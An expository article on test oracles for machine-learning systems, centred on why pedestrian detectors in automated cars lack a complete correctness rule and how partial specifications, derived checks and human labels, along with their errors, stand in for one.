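# Test oracles for machine-learning systems whose correct outputs have no simple specification

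## What a test oracle is and why some programs lack one

A test oracle is the information and procedure a tester uses to decide whether a program's output is correct. It may be a printed table of sums for a pocket calculator, or the tax rules, worked through by hand, for a payroll program. Without an oracle, a tester who runs a program on ten million inputs learns little beyond whether it crashed.

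Many programs built with machine learning have no full oracle. Developers train such a program from examples because they cannot write down the right output for every input, and they face the same problem when they test it. As Abrecht, Gauerhof and colleagues note in *Testing Deep Learning-based Visual Perception for Automated Driving*, a 2021 survey from the car-parts maker Bosch, engineers who knew what a model should return for each input would not need machine learning. Testers therefore use substitutes that each cover only some cases, such as labels that people attach to individual images, conditions that relate several outputs, other programs for the same task, physical rules, or the behaviour of the whole vehicle.

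### The oracle as a function

Write x for an input and y for the output that the program returned. An oracle D is then a function with three possible values:

D(x, y) ∈ {pass, fail, no verdict}

This definition simplifies the one in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey of the field by Barr, Harman and colleagues. The survey defines an oracle as a partial function from the record of a test to true or false. "Partial" means that the function has no value for some records, and "no verdict" stands for those gaps. The record can hold more than one input and one output. Inputs can include the machine's configuration or the contents of a database, and outputs can include running time or power consumption. This extra information matters in practice. Cem Kaner's essay *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes a program that adds 2 and 2 and returns 4 but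 takes ten hours, which an oracle would pass if it compared only the numbers.

Oracles can be wrong, and to define their errors one needs something to compare them with. Barr and colleagues postulate a second oracle, G, which has a verdict for every test and is always right. They call it the "ground truth" and concede that nobody can know it except in trivial cases. (Machine-learning engineers use the same two words for the answers that people have recorded for a set of images. Those records contain mistakes, so "reference labels" is a safer name for them.) With G in hand, the two errors are easy to state:

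- A false alarm is a test where D returns "fail" although G returns "pass".
- A missed failure is a test where D returns "pass" although G returns "fail".

Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it passes is acceptable, which rules out missed failures, and complete if it passes everything acceptable, which rules out false alarms. In general, no oracle is both. In safety work, Abrecht and colleagues note, a missed failure may be catastrophic, while a false alarm does no direct harm. But they also quote the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer's warning that "false alarms kill an analyzer", because engineers will not accept a tool that keeps raising them.

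A partial oracle can judge some inputs or detect some faults, but not all. Some partial oracles give no verdict for certain inputs. For example, a table of sines for whole degrees has no entry for 12.5 degrees. Others always give a verdict but accept some wrong outputs. Kaner illustrates this with the product of 1.465732 and 2.74312. Few people know it offhand, but anyone can reject an answer of 7,000,000 at a glance. They would probably accept 5, although the true product is about 4.02.

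Barr and colleagues also include a probabilistic version of the definition, in which the oracle returns a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes-or-no verdict. It covers cases where a tester can get only a probability that the output is acceptable, or can tolerate some imprecision in the judgement.

The word "acceptable" is deliberate. Michael Bolton, a software tester who writes at DevelopSense, objects to definitions that rest on correctness alone. A calculator can return the right answer but display it in white on a white background. The clock on a computer's desktop can drift by a few tenths of a second every second, correct itself only at the top of each minute, and still be good enough for an owner who never notices. Bolton and his colleague James Bach therefore define an oracle as a means of recognising a problem during testing. This definition is looser than the function D and harder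 to automate. It does make clear that with any oracle, a failed test can refute the claim that a program works, but no number of passed tests can prove it.

### From Howden's term to four classes of oracle

William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978. In a 1981 text quoted by DevelopSense, he describes an external mechanism for checking output, which could be tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results or even informal descriptions of the design. He took for granted that testing requires such a mechanism.

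Elaine Weyuker disputed that assumption in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982). She argued that an oracle is often impractical to obtain and sometimes does not exist. One of her cases was the program that people write to find an answer they do not have. Testers of such software fall back on partial oracles, as in the 7,000,000 example, or on what Weyuker and her co-author Davis called a pseudo-oracle, a separately built program for the same task. Nearly three decades later, Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl observed in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (2011) that earlier foundational work had largely overlooked the oracle. They extended an older formal description of testing to include it.

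Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them into four classes. The largest, with 317 publications, concerns specified oracles, which judge a program against a formal specification. In an early system called DAISTS, a user might write the axiom that pushing an item onto a stack (a data structure in which the last item in is the first out) and then popping it off leaves the stack as it was, unless it was already full. DAISTS then ran both the axiom and the real code and compared the results. This approach requires somebody to write a specification, and few projects have one. Even when one exists, it may be too abstract to compare with the program's output.

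Derived oracles, the subject of 245 publications, take their information from something other than a specification: an earlier version of the program, its documentation, a rival implementation, or records of past runs. This information can be misleading. For example, the tool Daikon monitors a program's runs and lists conditions that held every time, which a tester can then enforce on later runs. Many of these conditions held only by chance in the runs Daikon monitored. People are supposed to remove these, but in one experiment reported by Barr and colleagues, participants misclassified half of the incorrect conditions.

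Another 76 publications deal with implicit oracles, which rely on general knowledge of what is nearly always a fault, such as a crash, a memory leak, or two processes waiting forever for each other. Testers can use these oracles without knowing what the program is for, so they apply to almost any software.

The last 56 publications deal with cases where there is no automated oracle and a person must judge the output. Researchers try to reduce that person's work by cutting the number and length of the tests or by making them easier to read. One group generated test strings that looked like real language instead of random characters, and found that people judged the results faster and more accurately.

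These counts come from searches for keywords that the surveyors chose for each class, so they are a rough guide to where researchers put their effort, but not to what testers do in practice. According to the surveyors, most testers in industry have neither a formal specification nor an automated partial oracle and must check outputs by hand. Only about 8% of the literature addressed this situation.

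### Three programs

How much of an oracle a tester can have depends on the program. Take a routine that sorts a list of numbers. Two conditions settle whether its output is right: the numbers must be in non-decreasing order, and each number must occur exactly as often as it did in the input. Neither condition would do alone. An empty list is in perfect order, and an untouched copy of the input has all the right numbers. Together they accept every correct result and reject every incorrect one, and a programmer can write the check in a few lines without knowing how to sort. As far as the output list goes, this oracle is both sound and complete. (It has no bearing on whether the routine took ten hours.)

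Now take a routine that computes the sine of an angle. Here a formula fixes the right answer for every input, but the tester does not have the value to hand for an arbitrary x. What the tester does have is a set of identities:

- −1 ≤ sin x ≤ 1
- sin(−x) = −sin x
- sin(x + 2π) = sin x
- sin²x + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1

The last three conditions link the outputs for two related inputs, and testers call such conditions metamorphic relations. Computers round numbers, so the check needs a tolerance. A tolerance that is too tight will cause false alarms, and one that is too loose will let failures through.

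Even with a perfect tolerance, the identities are only a partial oracle. Suppose a programming mistake makes the routine compute sin 3x. That function stays between −1 and 1, changes sign with x, repeats every 2π, and satisfies the sum of squares, so the routine passes all four checks on every input even though almost all of its outputs are wrong. Checking a single known value can expose the fault, because the sine of 30 degrees is 0.5 and the faulty routine returns 1.

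The third program finds pedestrians in images from a camera in an automated car. A learned function turns each image into a list of detections. Each detection has a box (a rectangle in the image), a class such as "pedestrian", and a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for detections the function ranks as more certain. This function is the component under test, and it processes each image independently of the ones before.

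A picture might show a crossing with two adults in the road and a child half hidden by a parked van. The detector might return boxes around the two adults, with confidences of 0.94 and 0.88, and a third box around a litter bin, with a confidence of 0.41. No formula gives the correct list of boxes, and no short set of conditions, like the two for sorting, separates correct lists from incorrect ones. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a requirement that "a person should be detected". People understand it at once, but a machine cannot check it until somebody specifies how it applies to people who are partly hidden or far away, and nobody has a complete specification.

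Yet anyone who looks at the picture can see that the child is missing from the list. This differs from Weyuker's programs, where the answer is well defined but nobody knows it. A person usually knows the right answer for a given image, but nobody can turn that knowledge into a rule for the next million images.

*Software Testing for Machine Learning* (Marijan and Gotlieb, 2022) instead attributes the missing oracle to randomness, because learned systems reason in probabilities, can change as they take in more data, and so may return different outputs for the same input. This makes testing harder, but it cannot be the main problem here. Once developers freeze a detector, it will return practically the same list for the same picture every time, and the tester still has no rule for checking that list.

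### Terms from machine learning

The pedestrian detector is a neural network, a function made of many layers of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on a large number of adjustable values called weights. An algorithm sets those weights using the training set, a collection of examples, which here are images with the correct boxes drawn in. The developers keep a separate collection, the test set, out of training and use it to estimate how well the network does on new images. The operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which the makers intend an automated vehicle to work, for instance city streets in daylight and dry weather.

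Marijan and Gotlieb point out that machine-learning researchers and software testers mean different things by "testing". Researchers mean measuring accuracy on a held-out dataset, mostly to improve the model. Software testers also check whether the component is robust, reliable and works with the rest of the system, and they look for faults, which in a learned system can be in the training data as easily as in the code. An average score is of limited use for finding faults, because a detector that finds 95% of pedestrians overall may still miss most of the ones who use wheelchairs.

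Testers also have to decide how much of the car to include. Abrecht and colleagues describe four set-ups. The smallest feeds stored images into the network. A larger one includes the physical camera, with its lens and sensor. In another, a simulator generates the images from a description of a scene. The largest tests the system in a closed loop, so that the vehicle's actions change what the camera records next.

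### Three groups of oracle for camera-based networks

Abrecht and colleagues sort the oracles available for networks of this kind into three groups. Ground-truth-based oracles compare the output with reference labels, each of which specifies the correct output for only one image. The comparison uses a measure such as intersection over union, which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. People draw most labels for real images by hand. Simulated images need no hand labeling, and their labels are exact to the pixel, because the software that draws a pedestrian also records the pedestrian's position. However, someone must then show that results on simulated images carry over to real ones.

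Specification-based oracles use partial specifications, which are written conditions that a correct output must meet but that don't specify the exact output. Some conditions describe how the network should behave. For example, a tiny change to the pixels should not change the result, and a detected pedestrian should not jump across the road between two video frames. Others are based on the vehicle and its hazards. A requirement can be stricter for a pedestrian the car could reach within a few seconds than for one at the far end of the street, because the nearer pedestrian matters more.

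Derived oracles check a network by comparing outputs, either from several networks built for the same task or from one network on related images. For example, if a tester shifts an image ten pixels to the left, an object detector's bounding boxes should also move ten pixels left.

These groups overlap. The survey lists the shifted-picture check both as a partial specification and as a derived oracle. The scheme also does not exactly match the four classes of Barr and colleagues. Reference labels are mostly the work of human oracles, stored for reuse. Implicit oracles have no group of their own, and for perception they would reveal little anyway, because a detector that overlooks a child still returns a well-formed list, with one box missing, instead of crashing.

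The scheme usefully brings together methods that developed separately. The survey draws on software testing, machine learning, computer vision, automated driving and the study of cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical machinery. Labels and overlap measures are commonly used in computer vision, derived oracles come from software testing, and closed-loop simulation was already routine for driver-assistance systems.

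A tester can generate millions of random lists for the sorting routine and check every result against the same two conditions. A tool that generates new street scenes may leave the tester with a million pictures and no way to tell whether the program handled them correctly. Abrecht and colleagues raise this problem for concolic testing, a technique that analyses a program to construct inputs for behaviour that earlier tests did not reach. They point out that each new input needs an oracle and that it is unclear where the oracle would come from, and they conclude that testers have to choose inputs and oracles as pairs. Their survey ends with eight test sets for one perception function, each with its own purpose. One holds ordinary labelled images and measures average performance, another holds real images with deliberate disturbances such as partial occlusion, and another consists of image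 sequences from test drives, which testers can use to check whether detections stay consistent over time.

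## Why no complete rule exists for categories such as pedestrian

Perhaps engineers lack a rule for spotting the missing child behind the van only because they haven't tried hard enough. The argument that they would fail anyway rests on four premises:

1. An oracle for millions of images has to be machine-checkable, so that a program can apply it to pixels without asking a person.
2. A rule for "pedestrian" has to use other terms, such as "leg" and "torso".
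3. Nobody can fully define those terms in pixels either.
4. The open road keeps producing new cases, so a finite list of examples cannot take the place of a rule.

If all four hold, nobody can write a complete oracle for a pedestrian detector.

Checks need to be automated mostly because of cost. A person can label single images, but no company can hire enough people to look at everything a fleet of cars records.

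*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) uses dictionary definitions to show that defining a term requires other terms. Merriam-Webster defines a pedestrian as "a person going on foot", which excludes people in wheelchairs. Writing "person" instead solves that, but the entry for "person" leads to "human", which doesn't help a programmer. Each definition replaces a word with others that are supposedly more basic, without ever reaching something a program can measure. Every definition outside mathematics has this defect, but it causes more trouble in perception because the words are so far from the data. A payroll program receives a salary as a number, in the same terms as the tax rules, whereas a perception program receives a grid of brightness values from a camera and has to meet a requirement about humans.

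New cases make it hard for testers to replace a rule with a list of all situations. Abrecht and colleagues report that a model of the road network alone, with its types of road, lanes and markings, allowed 1.8 × 10¹² combinations, and that adding a single pedestrian raised the number to 7.6 × 10³⁴. These counts cover only the features that the modellers had thought of. The size of the problem depends on the operational design domain. Gauerhof (2024), in *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving*, notes that a slow vehicle on private ground, among people trained for the site, may have a simpler environment. City streets remain complex and change over time.

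Some engineers would use the examples as the specification. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) describes training data as an implicit specification of what people want from perception, which is to detect all and only the things that affect the car's decisions. It adds that nobody has a clear way to express this in a formal language. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* treats the dataset as part of the specification, and in some cases as the only one available. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, reject this approach because a training set is finite and may not represent the road. A specification is valuable because it also covers cases that nobody has collected.

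Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how much a missing specification limits the use of the software verification and testing methods recommended by ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles. Without a specification, only 52% of the testing methods remain usable (weighted by how strongly the standard recommends each one), even if engineers can understand the implementation, compared with 97% when there is a specification but the implementation is a black box. The lack of a rule for "pedestrian" therefore limits testing much more than the opacity of neural networks does. Opacity is the bigger limit for verification methods, which include reading through the code. Only 26% of these remain usable with a specification and a black-box implementation, compared with 50% with an understandable implementation and no specification.

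### The grounding problem

Salay and Czarnecki start from a rule that sounds reasonable: an object is a pedestrian if it has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected, and is standing. In logic, leaving out the posture, an object I satisfies the rule if it contains parts l, l′, a, a′, t and h such that

Leg(l) ∧ Leg(l′) ∧ Arm(a) ∧ Arm(a′) ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Head(h) ∧ Connected(l, l′, t, a, a′) ∧ l ≠ l′ ∧ a ≠ a′

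The symbol ∧ means "and". The formula is exact about how the parts combine. Its last two conditions prevent a program from counting the same leg or arm twice. But to apply the formula to an image, a program must first determine whether a patch of pixels is a leg. A leg can be in shadow, under a long coat or made of carbon fibre, and table legs don't count. Nobody has a complete definition of "leg", so the formula only replaces one undefined concept with four others. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem and compare it to the symbol grounding problem in cognitive science, which concerns how symbols get their meaning.

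One proposed workaround is to specify the category with a visual template instead of logic. The template could be a wire-frame figure of a body or a deformable part model, whose parts can shift relative to each other to fit a picture. A program can compare the template directly with pixels, and a person can look at it and see roughly what it will match. But developers train the template partly on examples, so part of the definition still comes from data.

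A trained detector is also a rule that a machine can apply, because it computes an answer from pixels. Salay and Czarnecki require more of a specification. It must cover a large set of cases, have a formally defined meaning and allow automated queries, and a person who studies it must be able to grasp its limits. A neural network fails the last requirement, since nobody can tell from its weights which images it will get wrong. The premises therefore support only the claim that nobody has yet written a rule that decides from pixels what counts as a pedestrian and that people can also check by reading it. Nobody has proved that such a rule is impossible.

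### Conditions that settle some cases

Testers can do a good deal without a complete rule, and Salay and Czarnecki propose partial specifications written in a formal language. Take a component F that answers "yes" or "no" to the question of whether an object x is a pedestrian. Two kinds of condition are useful:

- A sufficient condition S: if x satisfies S, then F(x) must be "yes".
- A necessary condition N: if F(x) is "yes", then x must satisfy N.

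Their example of a sufficient condition is the rule about a standing figure with limbs, torso and head. Their example of a necessary condition is that the object is less than 8 feet tall. Together the two make a partial oracle:

- If x satisfies S, "yes" passes and "no" fails.
- If x violates N, "no" passes and "yes" fails.
- If x satisfies N but not S, there is no verdict.

An adult standing in the open at a crossing satisfies S, so a detector that misses her fails the test. A lamp post 20 feet tall violates N, so a detector that reports it as a pedestrian also fails. The oracle gives no verdict on the child half hidden by the van, who is under 8 feet tall but doesn't show two legs, or on the litter bin, which is short and has no limbs. It therefore catches neither of the mistakes that the detector made in that picture.

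The height condition is much easier to check than the one about limbs because height is a physical quantity, but one camera image is not enough to measure it. In a simple camera model, an object's height is H = hZ/f, where Z is its distance, and h and f are its image height and the focal length, both in pixels. With f = 1,000, a box 150 pixels tall surrounds something 1.5 metres tall at a distance of 10 metres, or 3 metres tall at 20 metres. Eight feet is about 2.44 metres, so the same box passes at one distance and fails at the other. The tester needs a separate distance measurement, for example from a laser scanner (lidar).

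The limit of 8 feet is also a compromise. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a forerunner of the 2018 report, used 9 feet. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, was 8 feet 11 inches, so he would have counted as a pedestrian under the earlier limit but not the later one. The lower limit catches more false detections but wrongly excludes a handful of people. Salay and Czarnecki are aware of such exceptions and claim only that the two conditions hold with high likelihood.

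Further constraints could shrink the undecided region, such as requiring a pedestrian to fit a certain outline or be within some distance of the road. Testers can also compare a thousand detections with the known spread of human heights to see whether something is wrong with the set, though this can't prove that any single detection is wrong.

Developers can also build such conditions into the car. In one design that Salay and Czarnecki describe, a programmed rule checks each object first, and the learned model handles only the objects that the rule can't classify. Testers then can't use the same conditions to check the model, because the conditions don't determine the right answer for any object it handles.

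### Hard cases on an ordinary street

Here is what the two conditions give for some scenes that a city driver might meet in a week:

| Scene | Standing figure with limbs, torso and head (S) | Under 8 feet (N) | Verdict on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a wheelchair | no | yes | none |
| Person behind a car, only the feet visible | no | unknown | none |
| Person pushing a bicycle that hides one leg | no | yes | none |
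| Full-length reflection in a shop window | yes | yes | pedestrian |
| Life-size poster of a standing woman | yes | yes | pedestrian |
| The same poster, 12 feet tall | yes | no | contradiction |

A tester could add a second sufficient condition, a seated figure in a chair with wheels, to cover the person in the wheelchair. A program would then need to recognise wheelchairs, which come in many shapes, and every further condition adds another kind of thing for it to recognise.

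S makes the opposite error with the reflection and the poster, accepting them when it shouldn't. In a single image, a good photograph of a person can look just like a person. The 12-foot poster satisfies the sufficient condition but violates the necessary one, so the two conditions can't both be true, and the rule about limbs isn't really sufficient. Salay and Czarnecki mention a constraint that might help, which is that a pedestrian cannot be in a shop window, where a human figure may be a mannequin. This would also exclude most reflections, but it would exclude a woman walking past the shop too, unless the program can tell whether she is in front of the glass or behind it. And a reflection can be relevant, since it may show somebody who is about to come round the corner.

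When only a pair of feet is visible behind a car, a human observer has no doubt that a pedestrian is there, because shoes on the ground imply a person above them. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) proposes that specifications cover this sort of variation explicitly. For pedestrians, it lists pose, extent, movement and activity, along with lighting, occlusion, clothing and how crowded the street is. A second part of the specification should set the detection range and the bounds on uncertainty and timing for each scenario. A tester can use such a list to choose which cases to collect, but someone still has to decide whether one visible shoe, or just the tip of one, is enough to count as a pedestrian, and two careful people may decide differently.

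Whether a person pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian depends more on convention than on visibility. She is on foot, so she fits the dictionary definition. If she puts one foot on a pedal and rolls, the image hardly changes, but many people would now call her a cyclist. This happens in real traffic. Gauerhof's list of fatal accidents in automated driving includes the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car ran over a pedestrian pushing her bike, although a safety driver was on board.

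### Letting a learned model define the terms

A neural network might learn what a leg looks like even if nobody can write it down. Neuro-symbolic research, which combines neural networks with logical rules, attempts this kind of learning. *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to robot safety requirements such as "do not point a knife at a human". Experts write the rules in logic. A neural network then assigns each statement in a rule a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.9 for the statement that the robot will collide with an obstacle. A second program combines these numbers, multiplying them for "and" and taking roughly the largest for "or". The training labels only need to indicate whether a scene satisfies a whole rule. When the combined result is wrong, the training procedure traces the error back through the rule and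 adjusts the network.

The method in *GRAIL* (2026) learns what relations between objects mean by interacting with an environment, with weak guidance from a language model. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) uses no defined terms. An engineer supplies a reference image, such as a picture of a fire, and a pretrained network converts it into a list of numbers, which the monitor compares with the current view.

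These methods make rules applicable to images, but someone must still test the network that recognises knives or fire, and that test needs its own oracle. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* why this test is necessary. Their example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and whose network learns only from whether stopping was right. Either reason is enough to stop, so the network can label every pedestrian "red light" and still make every decision correctly, which means high accuracy doesn't reveal the error. Now suppose a new rule lets the car proceed in an emergency if no pedestrians are on the street. A network that labels pedestrians "red light" will drive on even when they are there. A formal proof that the car always stops for "pedestrian" would not prevent this, because it would apply only to what the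 network labels "pedestrian".

Such mix-ups can arise whenever nobody labels the concepts directly, including when a system is trained on whole rules, as Ye and colleagues do. Their system starts from a pretrained object detector, which probably makes gross confusions less likely, but they call the resulting concepts only "softly" grounded. Direct labels for every concept would help more, but a person would again have to look at images one at a time. Splitting "pedestrian" into parts can still help locate where a detector goes wrong. Gauerhof warns, in a discussion of work that looks for body parts in a detector's internal representations, that this can also mislead when the parts are not well defined.

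### Looking for occupied space instead

A car that only has to avoid hitting things may not need the category "pedestrian" at all. Salay and Czarnecki compare a requirement to detect all pedestrians within 10 metres with a requirement to detect all obstacles within the same distance. They consider the pedestrian requirement impossible to specify completely, but they think the obstacle requirement can be made precise and that engineers can program it with lidar or radar and ordinary signal processing. The obstacle requirement is also stricter, since anything that detects all obstacles detects all pedestrians. Abrecht and colleagues cite a similar position from Zoox, a developer of automated vehicles: a car needn't always classify objects correctly, but it must not miss a relevant one.

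Probably the best objection is that testers could use the category "obstacle" instead of "pedestrian", which would resolve several hard cases. A wheelchair user occupies space whether or not they count as a pedestrian, and a poster of a person is part of the wall it hangs on. "Obstacle" has doubtful cases of its own, such as a drifting plastic bag or a cloud of exhaust, but the tester can at least measure where something reflects a laser beam.

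However, a car also has to anticipate movement. Salay and Czarnecki point out that it is harder to predict how a pedestrian will move in the next few seconds than how an object that only obeys simple physical laws will move, so the car should plan more cautiously around people. If it cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles, it must identify which one is a person. If only a pedestrian's feet are visible behind a parked car, a map of occupied space may show little besides the parked car and not indicate that someone could step out. Restating the task gives testers a good oracle for part of it, but the rest still depends on recognising people.

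### Setting requirements for the whole vehicle

Requirements such as "do not hit anyone" are easier to state for a car than for its camera-based detector, and practitioners do start with requirements for the whole vehicle. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), an interview study, quotes an engineer who doubted that precise specifications for all functions were feasible but said their team had high-level metrics for things like safety and traffic comfort. To test the detector separately, however, somebody has to translate the vehicle's requirement into one for the detector.

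*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) gives a worked example of that translation for an emergency braking system. Its developers require the recognition component to identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios whenever the radar reports less than four seconds to a collision. The four-second threshold has a solid basis, because they checked it against braking distances at different speeds, but the requirement still leaves "pedestrians" undefined. A companion requirement is that the component reject false positives that do "not resemble the training data", which also needs a definition.

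*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a more formal device, the perception contract. The contract assigns a set of acceptable perception outputs to each true state of the system, and engineers define it in relation to a set of states that the controller can keep the system within. The perception module conforms if, at least in the relevant environments, each output is in the set for the true state. A contract for a camera that estimates a car's position in its lane needs no human categories such as pedestrian. But if the car's safety depends on where people are, the true state has to include them, and testers must find out where they were. Requirements for the whole vehicle help testers decide which errors matter, but they don't specify which pixels show a person.

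### Learned components that do have a specification

The grounding argument covers categories that people recognise but can't define, and many learned components don't involve such categories. One example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed a large table that scores each possible piece of advice, such as a turn to the left or right, for combinations of distance, direction and speed. The table took up a lot of memory, so researchers trained small neural networks to approximate it. A tester can pick any entry, run the network on the same inputs and compare the results. For inputs between entries, the tester needs an agreed way to interpolate, and some tolerance is reasonable when two turns have almost equal scores. This comparison doesn't test whether the table gives good advice or whether the aircraft's sensors measured the distance correctly.

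The people who trained those networks knew the right output for each input and used machine learning because they wanted a smaller program. So Abrecht and colleagues' remark that engineers who knew the right outputs would not need machine learning is too strong as a general statement. Salay and Czarnecki propose requiring developers to use ordinary programming wherever it can acceptably implement a safety requirement, a rule that would be pointless if developers always did so already. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* makes the more defensible claim that people generally use machine learning where no other solution performs as well, which allows for cases where the specification is perfectly clear.

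A specification can exist even when nobody has a good method for meeting it. Finding a good school timetable is hard, but a short program can check that no teacher is in two rooms at once, so a learned component that proposes timetables would have a reliable oracle for that condition. Some perception tasks are an intermediate case. A laser can measure the distance to the car in front, even though no formula extracts it from a single photograph. The claim that machine learning is used where a specification is missing holds best for outputs like "pedestrian", where a person looking at the picture is the final authority on the right answer.

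## Human labels as the expected output

For the crossing with two adults and a half-hidden child, a person's reference label would hold three boxes, each marked "pedestrian". A set of labelled images then makes a simple oracle for an output y on an image x:

- If x is in the set and y matches its label, the test passes.
- If x is in the set and y does not match its label, the test fails.
- If x is not in the set, there is no verdict.

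Almost every image that a car records falls under the last line. Even the video frame a fraction of a second after a labeled one is a new input, with no label until somebody makes one. Its boxes should be in nearly the same places, but a label can't express that rule because it covers only one image.

Developers also need labels much earlier than they need most other oracles. Liem and Panichella (2020), in *Oracle Issues in Machine Learning and Where to Find Them*, point out that the oracle for ordinary software can come from someone unconnected to the programmer, whereas supervised learning can't begin without expected outputs. The training and test labels usually come from the same people following the same instructions. If those instructions leave out wheelchair users, the detector learns to ignore them and still passes the test, because the test labels leave them out too.

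### From written instructions to a finished label

Labelling instructions list the classes and settle cases that annotators are likely to dispute. KITTI, a widely used driving dataset from 2012, has separate classes for pedestrians, seated people and cyclists. Its guidelines set a minimum height of 25 pixels, and it marks some image regions as "don't care", where annotators left objects unlabelled.

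Good labelling instructions are hard to write before the labelling starts. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs each labelled with one of 1,000 classes. They first asked annotators to mark every visible object. The annotators found objects a few dozen pixels across, which they could recognise only by zooming in and guessing from the surroundings, so the labels came to depend on how hard each person looked. The team changed the rule to cover only objects that people notice on first viewing, and also had to decide how to treat toy guns and faces in mirrors. After these changes, the annotators had to go back over images they had already finished.

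Labels also depend on how the question is worded. The makers of ImageNet searched the web for a class name and asked people whether each picture showed that class. *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, a 2020 study of 10,000 of the images, distinguishes this validation from classification, where a person chooses among alternatives. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) shows a photograph that was accepted as a "quill", although "feather boa" is clearly the better answer when the options are compared.

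Quality control comes next, in which other people check the labels or repeat the work. For Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in which annotators outlined objects down to the pixel, Cordts and colleagues reported in 2016 that annotation and quality control took more than an hour and a half per image on average. A camera running at 30 frames per second records 5,000 images in under three minutes, but labeling and checking them at that rate would take one person about 7,500 hours, or almost four years of full-time work.

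Boxes take less time to draw than outlines, but good ones still take a long time. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) measured the time for pedestrians in KITTI. Drawing a box directly took 44 seconds, while the most thorough procedure took nearly four minutes per box. Combining two ways of finding and drawing boxes took 104 seconds, and asking many different people short questions about what was inside took another 125 seconds.

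### Slips, unclear images and ill-fitting classes

A slip is a wrong answer to a question that has a clear right answer, and annotators can usually fix it by looking again. *AutoVDC* (2025), a study of automated data cleaning, lists 39 faulty annotations in a KITTI test set, including a van labelled as a car and bounding boxes that were badly centred or the wrong size.

Adding annotators doesn't help when the image itself is unclear. If a dark shape at the end of the street could be a person or a post, more annotators would only confirm that nobody can tell. Even when the image is clear to the annotator, preprocessing can remove the labelled object before the image reaches the network. Liem and Panichella found a photograph of a kneepad that became a blank white patch when software cropped it to the networks' input size. The label was right for the photograph but useless for testing the networks,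 because the cropped image didn't show the kneepad.

The third defect is a set of classes that does not match what the images show. ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and it allows only one label for an image of a desk with a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse. Seca (2021), in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning*, asks whether a picture of a bucket of oranges should be labelled "bucket" or "oranges". Somebody has to change the classes or allow several answers, because more careful annotation won't settle such questions. Pedestrian labels have the same problem. Penquitt and colleagues scored each box by multiplying the share of people who saw a real human by the share who saw someone walking, running or standing. A wheelchair user would presumably score close to zero, since most people would answer "sitting".

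### Wrong labels in common test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten well-known test sets of images, text and sound for label errors. People could not recheck millions of labels, so the researchers used a model to find suspicious ones. They flagged the items where the model gave the recorded label the lowest probability relative to its most probable alternative. Five paid workers then reviewed each flagged item (or a sample, for two very large datasets) and chose the recorded label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. The researchers counted a recorded label as an error if fewer than three workers supported it.

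About half of the flagged labels turned out to be wrong. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the ten sets, from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to 10.12% for the sketches of QuickDraw. In ImageNet the workers rejected 2,916 labels, or 5.83%. Their answers match the three defects roughly:

| Workers' verdict on the 2,916 rejected ImageNet labels | Number | Most likely defect |
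|---|---|---|
| A majority chose the model's suggestion | 1,428 | slip |
| No majority for any answer | 598 | unclear image |
| A majority saw both classes | 597 | ill-fitting classes |
| A majority saw neither class | 293 | ill-fitting classes, or a slip |

The last row is uncertain because the workers saw only two of the 1,000 labels, and a third might have been correct.

These figures are lower bounds, since nobody rechecked the labels that the model had not flagged. Volkov and colleagues asked trained annotators to check every image and found about 12% of the labels wrong, twice as many, including the 3.8% of images that show no ImageNet class. They also found that a third of the images need more than one label, whereas four earlier efforts had put the share between 11% and about 22%. Some of the difference comes from closer inspection and some from the rule about which objects count,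 so a dataset's error rate depends partly on the instructions for checking it. The seven annotators, all from European backgrounds, were not experts and had to look up snake species online.

Liem and Panichella wanted to find faults in the oracle without rechecking everything. They ran four well-known networks on the same 50,000 images and picked out the 2,269 where none of the four had the recorded label among its top five guesses. They then calculated the entropy of each network's output,

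H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the network gives to class i. H is 0 if the network puts everything on one class, and about 10 if it spreads its probability evenly over all 1,000. When all four networks had high entropy, the image might contain no clear object, as with the blank patch. When all four were confident and agreed with each other, something else in the picture might be more prominent than the labelled object. In one photograph labelled "bucket", every network answered "baseball" with a confidence of 1.0.

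Liem and Panichella also searched WordNet, a database of word meanings, for classes that overlap. The search found "laptop" and "notebook", which the networks confused 114 times, but WordNet also listed "corn" and "acorn" as synonyms, so a person has to check the results. They give examples of faulty labels but don't say how many of the 2,269 were faulty. Because all four networks learned from labels made in the same way, they may share mistakes, which the method can't detect.

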